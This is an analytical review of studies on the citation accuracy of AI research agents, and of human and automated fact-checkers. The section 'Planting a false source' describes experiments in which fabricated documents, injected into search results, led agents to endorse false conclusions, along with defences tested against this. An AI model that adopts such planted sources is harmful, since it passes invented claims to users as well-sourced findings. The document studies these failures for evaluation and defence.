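More searching probably lowers GPT-5.4's citation support, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. Lower citation support also doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate report, because an agent that searches more could find better evidence and still cite it less carefully. In *W&D* (2026), agents that ran several searches at once answered factual questions more accurately than agents that ran one at a time. When asked for the United Nations' figure for the share of parliamentary seats women held in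 Northern Africa in 2021, the agent with parallel searches found several figures and chose the one from an official UN report. The other agent relied on an unofficial database and got the answer wrong. The researchers found this pattern by reading the agents' logs, so it explains some of the gains but doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### Where errors enter

In many research agents, several language models divide the work. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* looks for the component that introduces each error in three open-source systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q.

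The method compares each component's output with the material that component received. If a searcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it faithfully, the searcher gets the blame. A sentence fails in one of four ways:

- *Hallucination*: the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports it, but a necessary part of that input has no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the input has citations, but the sentence has none.
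- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence keeps only some of the citations it needs.

The researchers ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per component from each run, or whole extracts where a component copied text. Here are the shares that failed:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
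| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter (writes the draft) | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers' summaries offer some support for the overload explanation. Each summary in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit covers a single page, while each summary in AI-Q covers all the pages returned for a query. AI-Q's failure rate is far higher, even though its search tool returns only three results per query. But different models wrote the summaries, so the number of pages may not fully explain the difference.

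The choice of model also complicates comparisons between roles within a system. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. The orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2, while the researcher runs on a much smaller model. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Running AI-Q with the same model in every role would separate the effect of the model from that of the role, but the paper leaves that to future work.

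In AI-Q, 84.7% of the citation errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. Its share is high partly because the tracing procedure starts with the component that wrote the final report and stops as soon as it finds an error. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the procedure attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore measures how often the last step added an error, and some of those sentences may already have been wrong.

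One error that did reach the final report concerned the US Space Force's plans to monitor objects between the Earth and the Moon. The search tool's summary included a made-up commitment to put the tracking data into shared databases. The researcher repeated this claim and linked it to two real news articles that don't mention the commitment. The orchestrator reworded the researcher's note but kept the links, so the claim looked well sourced in the final report.

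Most errors in the final reports of AI-Q and MS-Agent were in the citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the labels of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit did worse, since 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations, often invented statistics attached to real sources.

The researchers then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the raw extracts instead of the researcher agents' notes, and the other added a sentence to its instructions telling it not to use information without citations. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction, and report quality hardly changed. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so a gain of about 5 points could be chance. Comparing the results question by question might show a clearer effect,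 but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

A language model assigns the verdicts. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. That is good enough to tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 71%, but differences of a few points mean little.

### Revising a report

Users often ask for changes after reading a report, so the agent has to rewrite text that already has citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five agents write reports on 266 questions and then revise them. Each revision request named a missing point, asked for a format change such as adding a glossary, or only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

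The table shows the average number of claims per report that the cited pages supported. I used the paper's averages to calculate the percentages, which are shares of all cited claims.

| Agent | First report | After "reflect" | After a content request | After a format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 20.6 (70%) | 16.1 (67%) | 11.4 (50%) | 13.3 (58%) |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 96.4 (77%) | 9.4 (38%) | 67.0 (57%) | 42.4 (47%) |
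| LangChain | 27.3 (76%) | 29.0 (72%) | 21.2 (70%) | 23.4 (75%) |
| DR Tulu | 43.0 (68%) | 41.4 (66%) | 42.4 (64%) | 44.8 (68%) |

(The fifth agent, Tongyi, isn't trained to give citations.)

After a format request, OpenAI's agent lost about a third of its supported claims and Perplexity's lost more than half, although such a request shouldn't affect the evidence. DR Tulu, an open-source agent, barely changed. After a content request, citations per report fell from 15.2 to 8.6 for OpenAI's agent but rose from 18.7 to 22.5 for DR Tulu.

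Perplexity's agent did worst when told to reflect, and 68% of its revised reports had no citations. Even among the claims that still had a citation, the share that was supported fell from 77% to 38%.

Chen and colleagues say that the causes aren't yet fully understood. In one example, a user asked for more detail about the creative abilities of DeepSeek's R1 model. The revised report's source list shrank from 34 entries to 20, and its section on the model's architecture lost its citation markers. The agent seems to have rewritten the report instead of editing it. The results for content requests also suggest rewriting. The agents made the requested change more than 90% of the time, but they also dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the expected points they had covered before.

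Two attempted fixes, tested on 75 questions with OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu, preserved more of the content but did not stop citation support from falling. In the first, a language model turned the request into a detailed editing plan. In the second, a separate model with web search made the revision. For content requests to OpenAI's agent, the share of dropped or weakened points fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the plan and to 10.7% with the separate model. But citation support fell by 26 points with the plan and 30 with the separate model, compared with 22 without either fix.

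Chen and colleagues ran significance tests on the results for expected points but not on those for citations. With this many questions, the largest citation losses are unlikely to be noise, but the small changes for DR Tulu could be. The checker read summaries of the cited pages, and the small model that wrote them may have left out supporting details. Such omissions would lower the scores both before and after revision, so they don't easily explain the drop.

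The agents were fairly weak by 2026 standards. The researchers also tried OpenAI's stronger o3 agent on ten questions, and support fell by 5 to 22 points, depending on the request. Ten questions are too few to tell whether better models revise more reliably. A claim that loses its citation may still be true, so these results show only how much a reader can verify.

### Planting a false source

An agent can also cite its sources accurately and still reach a false conclusion if a source is wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests how easily this happens. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model invented a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. One set of documents describes a fictitious new feature in Gaussian, a chemistry program, that supposedly solves the user's problem, and cites a made-up survey in which 92% of research groups had adopted it.

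The researchers checked that every conclusion was false. They then added the documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. Reports counted as adopting a conclusion only if they endorsed it, not if they just mentioned or rejected it.

No report adopted the false conclusion when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate was 58.3% with five.

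The timing mattered much more:

| When the documents could first appear | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| Later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Last search before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

A likely explanation is that an agent that sees a false document early has time to find other sources that contradict it or crowd it out. But the conditions differ in more than timing. Documents in the middle condition appeared only if they matched the agent's searches, so some agents may never have seen them. The first and last conditions are easier to compare, because in both the researchers put the documents directly into a list of results.

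Agents also adopted a document's conclusion more often when it looked like a scientific paper (61.0% of reports) than when it was a social media post (37.5%). The papers were fake, though preferring papers is sensible in general.

Google's agent adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when given three fake papers. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the papers through its interface for local sources. An agent might reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it found online, so this result is weaker evidence of what would happen in ordinary web searches.

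These figures can't be used to estimate how many ordinary reports are false, because that depends on how often agents encounter such documents. But a report that accurately cites a fake paper would pass a check of whether its sources support its claims, and only a comparison with other evidence would reveal the error.

The models could make that comparison. The researchers kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading, and three of those five were the models that ran the agents. These three models recognised the documents as misleading when asked to check them, but often accepted them while doing research. The selection also excluded any documents that fooled a checker, which might have misled the agents even more often.

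DeerFlow was tested with two defences. Without them, between 60% and 76% of its reports adopted the false conclusion. An instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified reduced this to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, the range was 15% to 62%.

The 62% came from Intern-S1-Pro, which did slightly better with either defence alone than with both. The difference is only four or five reports out of 100, so it may be due to chance. But the checking agent searched the same contaminated results as the first agent, and could have found the false document again and taken it as confirmation. It could also have removed true claims it failed to confirm, an error the adoption rate doesn't measure.

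## Studies of human experts as checkers

Researchers usually test an automated checker by comparing its verdicts with those of people, often experts if the subject is technical. Huang and colleagues also tested the experts, by hiding claims whose correct verdicts they already knew among the ones to be checked. The experts got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Most of these claims were errors the researchers had planted, so the figure doesn't measure the experts' accuracy on a normal report.

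### Hidden claims with known answers

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as a first author on the topic they checked and had reviewed papers in the area. The researchers chose students over professors because senior researchers in a pilot study often knew their field broadly but were less familiar with its details.

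Each expert wrote six research questions within their specialty. Three agents (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) each answered two of them, and the expert picked one report per agent to check. The researchers selected about 40 sentences from each of these reports, and the expert gave a verdict and a short justification for each sentence.

Nearly a quarter of the sentences in the test set were claims with known answers. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

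The researchers modelled the planted errors on mistakes that research agents make. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped two papers so each was credited with the other's finding. Elsewhere, they changed a figure of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. They also rewrote a sentence to describe persistence as the primary factor associated with language learners' listening scores, when the study had found only that it was among the factors.

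The true claims were narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model compared each one with its source, and then a person reviewed it.

About a month after the audits described below, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers. This suggests that most of their mistakes were oversights rather than disagreements, although people may be reluctant to dispute an error once someone has shown them where it is.

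### What the 60.8% measures

Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 were false and 23 were true. Someone who marked every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, well above the experts, without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

The paper doesn't give separate scores for the true and false claims, but its totals imply that the experts caught between 53% and 72.5% of the errors. Their score of 60.8% is 87 correct verdicts out of 143. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they rejected every true claim, they caught 87 errors, or 72.5%. The actual rate is probably near the bottom of that range, because the researchers had picked true claims that were easy to confirm.

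Accuracy on ordinary claims would be higher, since most of those are true. Suppose the experts accepted 21 of the 23 true claims, which means they caught 66 of the 120 errors. With the same skill, they would judge a little over 80% of claims correctly in a set where 27% were unsupported, the rate Huang and colleagues found among the claims they hadn't altered. They would still miss almost half of the errors. (This assumes that natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, which nobody has tested here.)

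The sample was also small. The 15 test reports cover five fields, and each expert checked three reports, so there seem to have been only five experts. One careless expert could have lowered the average considerably. Even if all 143 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 69%.

Still, the experts worked under favourable conditions. They knew the subjects, chose the reports they felt most confident about and had a financial reason to be careful. Because annotators' attention had faded over long sessions in the pilot, the researchers built an interface that let people save their progress and jump from a claim to its place in the report. A busy reader without such help seems unlikely to catch more.

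### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review the work of automated checkers instead of starting from nothing. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. An expert labels each claim and gives a reason.
2. An automated checker examines the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. The expert compares the two cases and accepts the checker's version only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
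4. The researchers update the label and the reason behind it, which produces a new version of the benchmark.
5. They score the checker against the updated labels.

The researchers ran three rounds of audits. The first used SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1, as the checker. The second and third used the researchers' own checker, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. The experts didn't know how good each checker was, and they were warned in the instructions that both the checker's verdicts and their own could be wrong.

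Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after one round, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three. The researchers also published a breakdown of how verdicts changed during an audit. They don't say which round it covers, but its totals match the accuracy before and after the first round. The counts below come from applying the breakdown's percentages to the 143 claims.

| Expert alone | Checker alone | Expert after audit | Share | Claims |
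|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The experts alone were right on 60.8% of the claims and the checker alone on 72.7%. The combination did better than either, at 80.4%.

The checker misled the experts on just 2.8% of all claims, but it could do so only where the expert was initially right and the checker was wrong. There were 23 such claims, and the experts switched to the wrong answer on four of them (17%). On another 40 claims, the expert was initially wrong and the checker was right, and the experts refused to change their answer on eight (20%). Overall, the experts settled 51 of the 63 disagreements correctly.

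The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that the expert and the checker both got wrong. They had usually made the same mistake, so there was no dispute to settle. Even an expert who ruled perfectly on every dispute would have reached only 89% in this round. Exceeding that requires a checker that finds something the expert missed, which may be why the later rounds, with stronger checkers, kept improving the labels.

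In one example from the paper, a report included the claim that researchers had proposed training dedicated reward models (models that predict human preferences) to evaluate long texts. The automated checker accepted this because it found a paper containing the same claim. The human expert judged it false because the work that paper cited had used existing language models as judges and trained no reward model.

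It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from better evidence. Since 84% of the hidden claims were false, an expert who gave in whenever the checker flagged a claim would usually have been right, even if the checker's argument was weak. The first-round score of 80.4% is below the 84% that experts would have scored by rejecting every claim. They can't have reached the final 90.9% that way, because that score requires catching at least 107 of the 120 errors and accepting at least 10 of the 23 true claims.

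The study also had no comparison group of experts who looked at the disputed claims again without seeing the checker's case. Being told that a claim is doubtful and getting a second look at it might help by themselves. Huang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as unaided labellers. That seems right for finding planted errors, but most claims in ordinary reports are true, so a checker that flags too much would have many more chances to lead experts to change a correct verdict.

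### Building DeepFact-Bench

The labels from the third round became DeepFact-Bench, which has 944 claims from 20 reports. These are the 621 test claims described above and 323 claims from five computer science reports, which the researchers' own team labelled. Each claim comes with its full report, a verdict and the reason for the verdict, so that others can challenge the label. The work took more than 400 hours of expert time, mostly for the initial labelling.

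Auditing makes the benchmark less independent. The researchers' own checker supplied the challenges in the last two rounds, and the researchers later used the labels to test that checker. Its challenges may have biased some labels towards its own interpretation of the evidence. The hidden claims offer some protection because their answers were fixed in advance, but they can't show whether the labels on ordinary claims became biased.

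Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They plan to rely mainly on automated auditors for future updates and to bring the experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if a human and an automated auditor both agreed. This rule raised accuracy on the hidden claims by about two points in the second round but lowered it by less than one point in the third, so neither rule is clearly better.

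A month after the audits, the experts labelled the ordinary claims again and matched their earlier verdicts 92.7% of the time. They could see all the checkers' verdicts and reasons as they relabelled, so this is a weak test of whether they would reach the same conclusions independently.

### How often human checkers agree

Most studies have no hidden answers and instead report how often two people give the same verdict. This agreement can be misleading. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which made the labels look more reliable without making them more accurate.

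Agreement also depends on whether annotators are given the evidence or have to find it themselves. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, pairs of graduate students classified 50 sentences from a research agent, with the relevant evidence in front of them. Their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), people with fact-checking experience had to find their own evidence to judge claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Their agreement was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another. The studies used different statistics and labels, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but one would expect lower agreement when annotators have to find the evidence.

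Two experts can agree on most claims and still have an agreement score of only 0.39. About a fifth of the claims in that set were false. If the experts also marked about a fifth false, two of them would agree on 68% of claims by chance, and a score of 0.39 would mean they agreed on about 80%. One of the two must be wrong on each of the other 20%, so the average expert would have an error rate of at least 10%.

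Wilde and colleagues also recorded the experts' reasoning and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly describe the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether those governments count as "most states".

A written rule can settle such cases, but different studies use different rules. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise. One report in Huang and colleagues' study included the claim that reinforcement learning was the most promising approach to scheduling projects under uncertainty. Their expert marked this claim inconclusive because few studies had compared the approach directly with the alternatives. Huang and colleagues count inconclusive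 claims as unsupported when they score checkers. Under Wilde and colleagues' rule, an expert with the same finding would mark the claim true.

The experts also missed some errors under their own rule. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that an automated judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Since the 60% combines errors with debatable wording, it doesn't show how many mistakes the experts made.

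Older benchmarks have similar problems. ExpertQA, the set of expert-written questions used in the link checks, also includes experts' verdicts on sentences from language models' answers. Huang and colleagues ran their automated checker on 200 sentences that these experts had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and it disagreed with 90 of the verdicts. The researchers judged 14 of those 90 sentences impossible to check. They gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new experts, who saw neither the old verdict nor the checker's. The new experts agreed with the checker on 28.

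One of the sentences defined an in-memory database as one that doesn't save data to disk. The original verdict was "correct", but many such databases do save to disk. If the new experts had reversed the same proportion of all 76 verdicts, about 71 of the 200 labels would change, which is a lot for labels given with such certainty. However, the new experts were allowed to use language models, which might make the same mistakes as the checker. ExpertQA also gives no reasons for its verdicts, so the new experts couldn't weigh those reasons against their own.

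The result was less one-sided for SciFact, a set of scientific claims that comes with the sentences used to judge them. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the evidence supplied with the claim didn't justify the label. For example, "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" was labelled true, but the cited abstract had ruled out only the gene's common variants. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for the label with the reasons for the checker's verdict. They could settle only ten, four of them in the checker's favour.

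### Readers with and without AI help

People without specialist training also miss many errors, and how many depends on what they see while checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The researchers had planted errors in the answers, making 30% of them wrong on average. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

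If 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of errors that a group caught follows from its accuracy and the share of answers it accepted:

catch rate = (accuracy − share accepted + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

The last two columns of this table are calculated in this way and are approximate.

| Help | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
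| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 98% |

Overall accuracy and people's confidence in their judgements barely differed between the groups. But readers with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others. They accepted nearly every answer, which was right for the 70% that were correct. They were also the fastest, at 25 seconds per judgement compared with 46 for readers who had the full article.

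The test put explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answers. Explanations from a model that was free to disagree should mislead people less. But people who had the full article still missed about a quarter of the errors, even though the answers were short and drawn from a text written for the public.

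In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI assistant that tried to reach the right verdict. Paid raters without specialist training checked 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini model. Working alone, they matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on sentences where it was unsure of its verdict.

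Showing raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but made them significantly worse on sentences it had misjudged. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved less on the correctly judged sentences, to 79.3%, but did no worse on the misjudged ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already found that people rely too much on AI when checking facts.

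In a later round, when raters had had more practice, their unaided accuracy was 82.7%, and showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences.

Trust may be part of the reason. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the more people trusted an AI fact-checking system, the more likely they were to follow its advice and the less likely they were to use the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence.

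Audit-then-Score also shows people a verdict with its reasoning, the format that misled Jain and colleagues' raters. The experts in Huang and colleagues' study may have resisted better because they knew the field, or because they had already recorded their own verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. But the evidence that experts resist bad advice comes from the 23 hidden claims on which they were right and the checker was wrong. They switched to the checker's verdict on four of these, and with so few cases the true rate of switching could plausibly be from 7% to 37%.

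## Tests of automated checkers against human labels

Experts in Huang and colleagues' study spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims. At that pace, the roughly 50,000 statements in Wang and colleagues' audit would have taken experts about 21,000 hours, so audits of that size rely on automated checkers.

Automated checkers differ in size and in what they read. Entailment models are small language models trained on pairs of texts to decide whether one follows from the other. Other small models, such as AttrScore from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), learn from examples of good and bad citations. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the claim, the cited page and written instructions. All of these read only the text the auditor supplies, so they can test whether a cited source supports a claim but not whether the claim is true. Checking agents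 can also judge truth because they search for their own evidence.

Counting the words that a claim and a passage share can't show whether the passage supports or contradicts the claim, though it would take less computation. In SciFact, a set of labelled scientific claims, a claim and a passage that supports it have about 6.4% of their words in common, compared with 5.5% for a claim and a passage that refutes it. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested better methods, including GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and concluded that checking citations automatically was "still very challenging".

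### Five checkers on the same citations

Goo and colleagues had four open models answer questions about the scientific literature. The models worked on their own and inside OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that write cited answers from research papers. Five checkers judged the citations. The share judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest.

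Part of that range comes from differences between the systems, but most of it comes from differences between the checkers. The 3% is for models working alone, and OpenScholar and PaperQA2 scored a few points higher with every checker. On the same sample of 300 citations, AttrScore flagged 4.3%, GPT-4o flagged 6.7%, and DeBERTa, an entailment model, flagged 17.7%.

The researchers also ran all five on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, where human labels show which verdicts are right. The accuracy column is calculated from the other two and the 137 supported and 71 unsupported pairs in the set:

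| Checker | Recall on supported claims | Catch rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% | 77% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 62% |
| RAGAS (a toolkit for grading cited answers) | 30% | 96% | 52% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 50% |

A checker that accepted every pair would be right 66% of the time, more often than any of the tested checkers except AttrScore. AttrScore's figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose its prompt using these 208 pairs. On 802 other SciFact pairs, it accepted 94% of the supported claims but rejected only 48% of the unsupported ones.

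DeBERTa and AttrScore differ mainly in strictness, which is why DeBERTa looks much worse in the table. Both give each pair a score and judge it supported if the score is above a chosen cut-off. Given a random supported pair and a random unsupported pair, AttrScore scores the supported one higher 88% of the time, DeBERTa 90% and GPT-4o 87%. With suitable cut-offs, the three would therefore perform about equally well on SciFact.

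Different cut-offs don't explain all of the disagreement. Here are the flags on the 300 citations, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Pair of checkers | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on what to flag | Agreement on what is supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
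| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Agreement on what to flag is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both checkers. DeBERTa flags so many citations that its agreement with AttrScore could not exceed 0.39, even if it flagged everything AttrScore did. That pair's low score therefore mostly reflects a difference in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flag similar numbers of citations and could have scored as high as 0.79, but they flag different citations, with only five in common.

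The high agreement on what is supported largely reflects how rare flags are. If AttrScore and GPT-4o had placed their 13 and 20 flags at random, they would still have scored about 0.95. The agreement of 0.30 on what to flag is low, but well above the 0.05 or so that random flags would have given.

Goo and colleagues therefore warn against comparing unsupported rates from papers that used different checkers. They also reject a majority vote among checkers, because the vote would have its own level of strictness, with nothing to show whether it was right. They report that giving the checker only the opening of each passage raises the unsupported rate severalfold. This strengthens the suspicion that Onweller and colleagues' support scores are low partly because pages were cut to 5,000 characters.

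### Correcting a measured rate

The measured rate mixes correct and false flags, so someone who knows how often a checker errs can work back to the true unsupported share, *u*. If *C* is the catch rate and *F* the false-flag rate (one minus the recall on supported claims), then

*u* = (measured rate − *F*) ÷ (*C* − *F*).

Suppose 20 of 200 claims are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of those, which is 16, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 180, which is 18. It therefore flags 34 claims, or 17% of the total. Correcting for the checker's errors gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true share of unsupported claims.

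*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Researchers don't know *C* and *F* exactly, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of claims with human labels. These estimates can be rough. If the calibration set has 50 supported claims and the true false-flag rate is 10%, the expected number of false flags is five, but three or seven would not be unusual. Three false flags would give a corrected rate of 14.9%, and seven would give 4.5%. The paper therefore adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set.

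*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when *C* − *F* is small, meaning that the checker flags good citations almost as often as bad ones. If a checker flags 50% of bad citations and 40% of good ones, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by ten.

The error rates must also describe the same unit as the measured rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer-transaction agents, reports a catch rate of about 20% for patterns of failure, but its correction required a catch rate for single turns of a conversation. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures only as an illustration. Using a catch rate for atomic claims to correct a rate for whole sentences would cause the same problem.

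In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's totals, and they acknowledge that this assumes the rates are the same across the full set.

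### Error rates that do not carry over

That assumption fails for Goo and colleagues' checkers. DeBERTa accepted only 25% of the supported claims in SciFact, so it should flag about three quarters of all sound citations. Yet it flagged only 17.7% of the 300 citations in the sample. Putting its SciFact error rates into the formula gives

(0.177 − 0.752) ÷ (0.972 − 0.752) = −2.61,

or an unsupported share of minus 261%. The result for GPT-4o is minus 126%, and even AttrScore comes out at minus 14%.

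DeBERTa flagged 17.7% of all citations in this sample. If it flags bad citations at least as often as good ones, it wrongly flagged at most 17.7% of the good ones. Its recall on supported claims is then at least 82% here, compared with 25% on SciFact.

A likely reason is that the sampled citations were easier to confirm. The models wrote their sentences with the passages in their input and probably reused some of the wording. SciFact's claims come from sentences in which scientists cited other papers, and the checker has to compare them with those papers' abstracts, which may word the same finding quite differently.

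Goo and colleagues use the SciFact figures to argue that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from checkers wrongly flagging good citations. The strict checkers may well make more of these mistakes, but SciFact can't show how many. Nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so the true rate could be near either end of the range, or outside it.

A checker's catch rate on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. With a cut-off set to catch 90% of the unsupported citations in one set, AttrScore caught only 37% of those in SciFact. The first set paired answers with unrelated passages from the same paper, which are easier to reject than a passage on the right topic that contradicts the claim. Even within SciFact, AttrScore with one prompt accepted 66% of supported claims in the smaller set and 87% in the larger one.

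A safer approach is to label some of the output that the audit is about. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++ that works this way. In its simplest form,

estimate = human rate on the sample + (checker's rate on the rest − checker's rate on the sample).

Suppose people check 100 of an agent's citations and find 12% unsupported. An automated checker flags 20% of the same 100 and 24% of the thousands that people didn't check. The estimated share of unsupported citations overall is 12% + (24% − 20%) = 16%. The full version of this method multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight chosen to reduce random error. The method doesn't require error rates from another dataset, but the human labels have to be correct and the sample has to resemble the rest of the citations.

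### Checkers that search for evidence

DeepFact-Bench, the set of claims that experts labelled and then revised, tests whether checkers can tell if a claim is true, rather than if its citation supports it. Huang and colleagues ran thirteen set-ups on its 621 test claims. The table shows eight of them, which used GPT-4.1 unless marked otherwise. The catch rates are approximate, because most were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

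| Checker | Accuracy | Recall on supported claims | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | 61% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 76% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 92% | 80% |

(The paper gives SmolAgents a recall of 86.7% on supported claims, but that doesn't fit its accuracy. The numbers do fit if 86.7% is its catch rate, as the table assumes. SmolAgents also got 72.7% of the hidden claims right when most of those were false, which it could hardly have done with a low catch rate.)

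About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would score about 60%. The first four checkers in the table score lower. These older methods split sentences into facts and look for support in short search excerpts, or snippets. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval and also turned two general research agents, GPT-Researcher and SmolAgents, into checkers.

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, then plans up to five searches. A smaller model summarises the retrieved documents, and DeepFact-Eval runs follow-up queries on each document to recover details the summary left out. If there is still too little evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

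It outperforms SAFE only because it accepts more of the supported claims. SAFE catches about as many unsupported claims but rejects nearly 60% of the supported ones. Huang and colleagues explain that few claims in a research report are confirmed word for word by a single sentence. The evidence is usually spread across a paper, and a snippet shows only a line or two of it. When these checkers find no match, they often label the claim unsupported.

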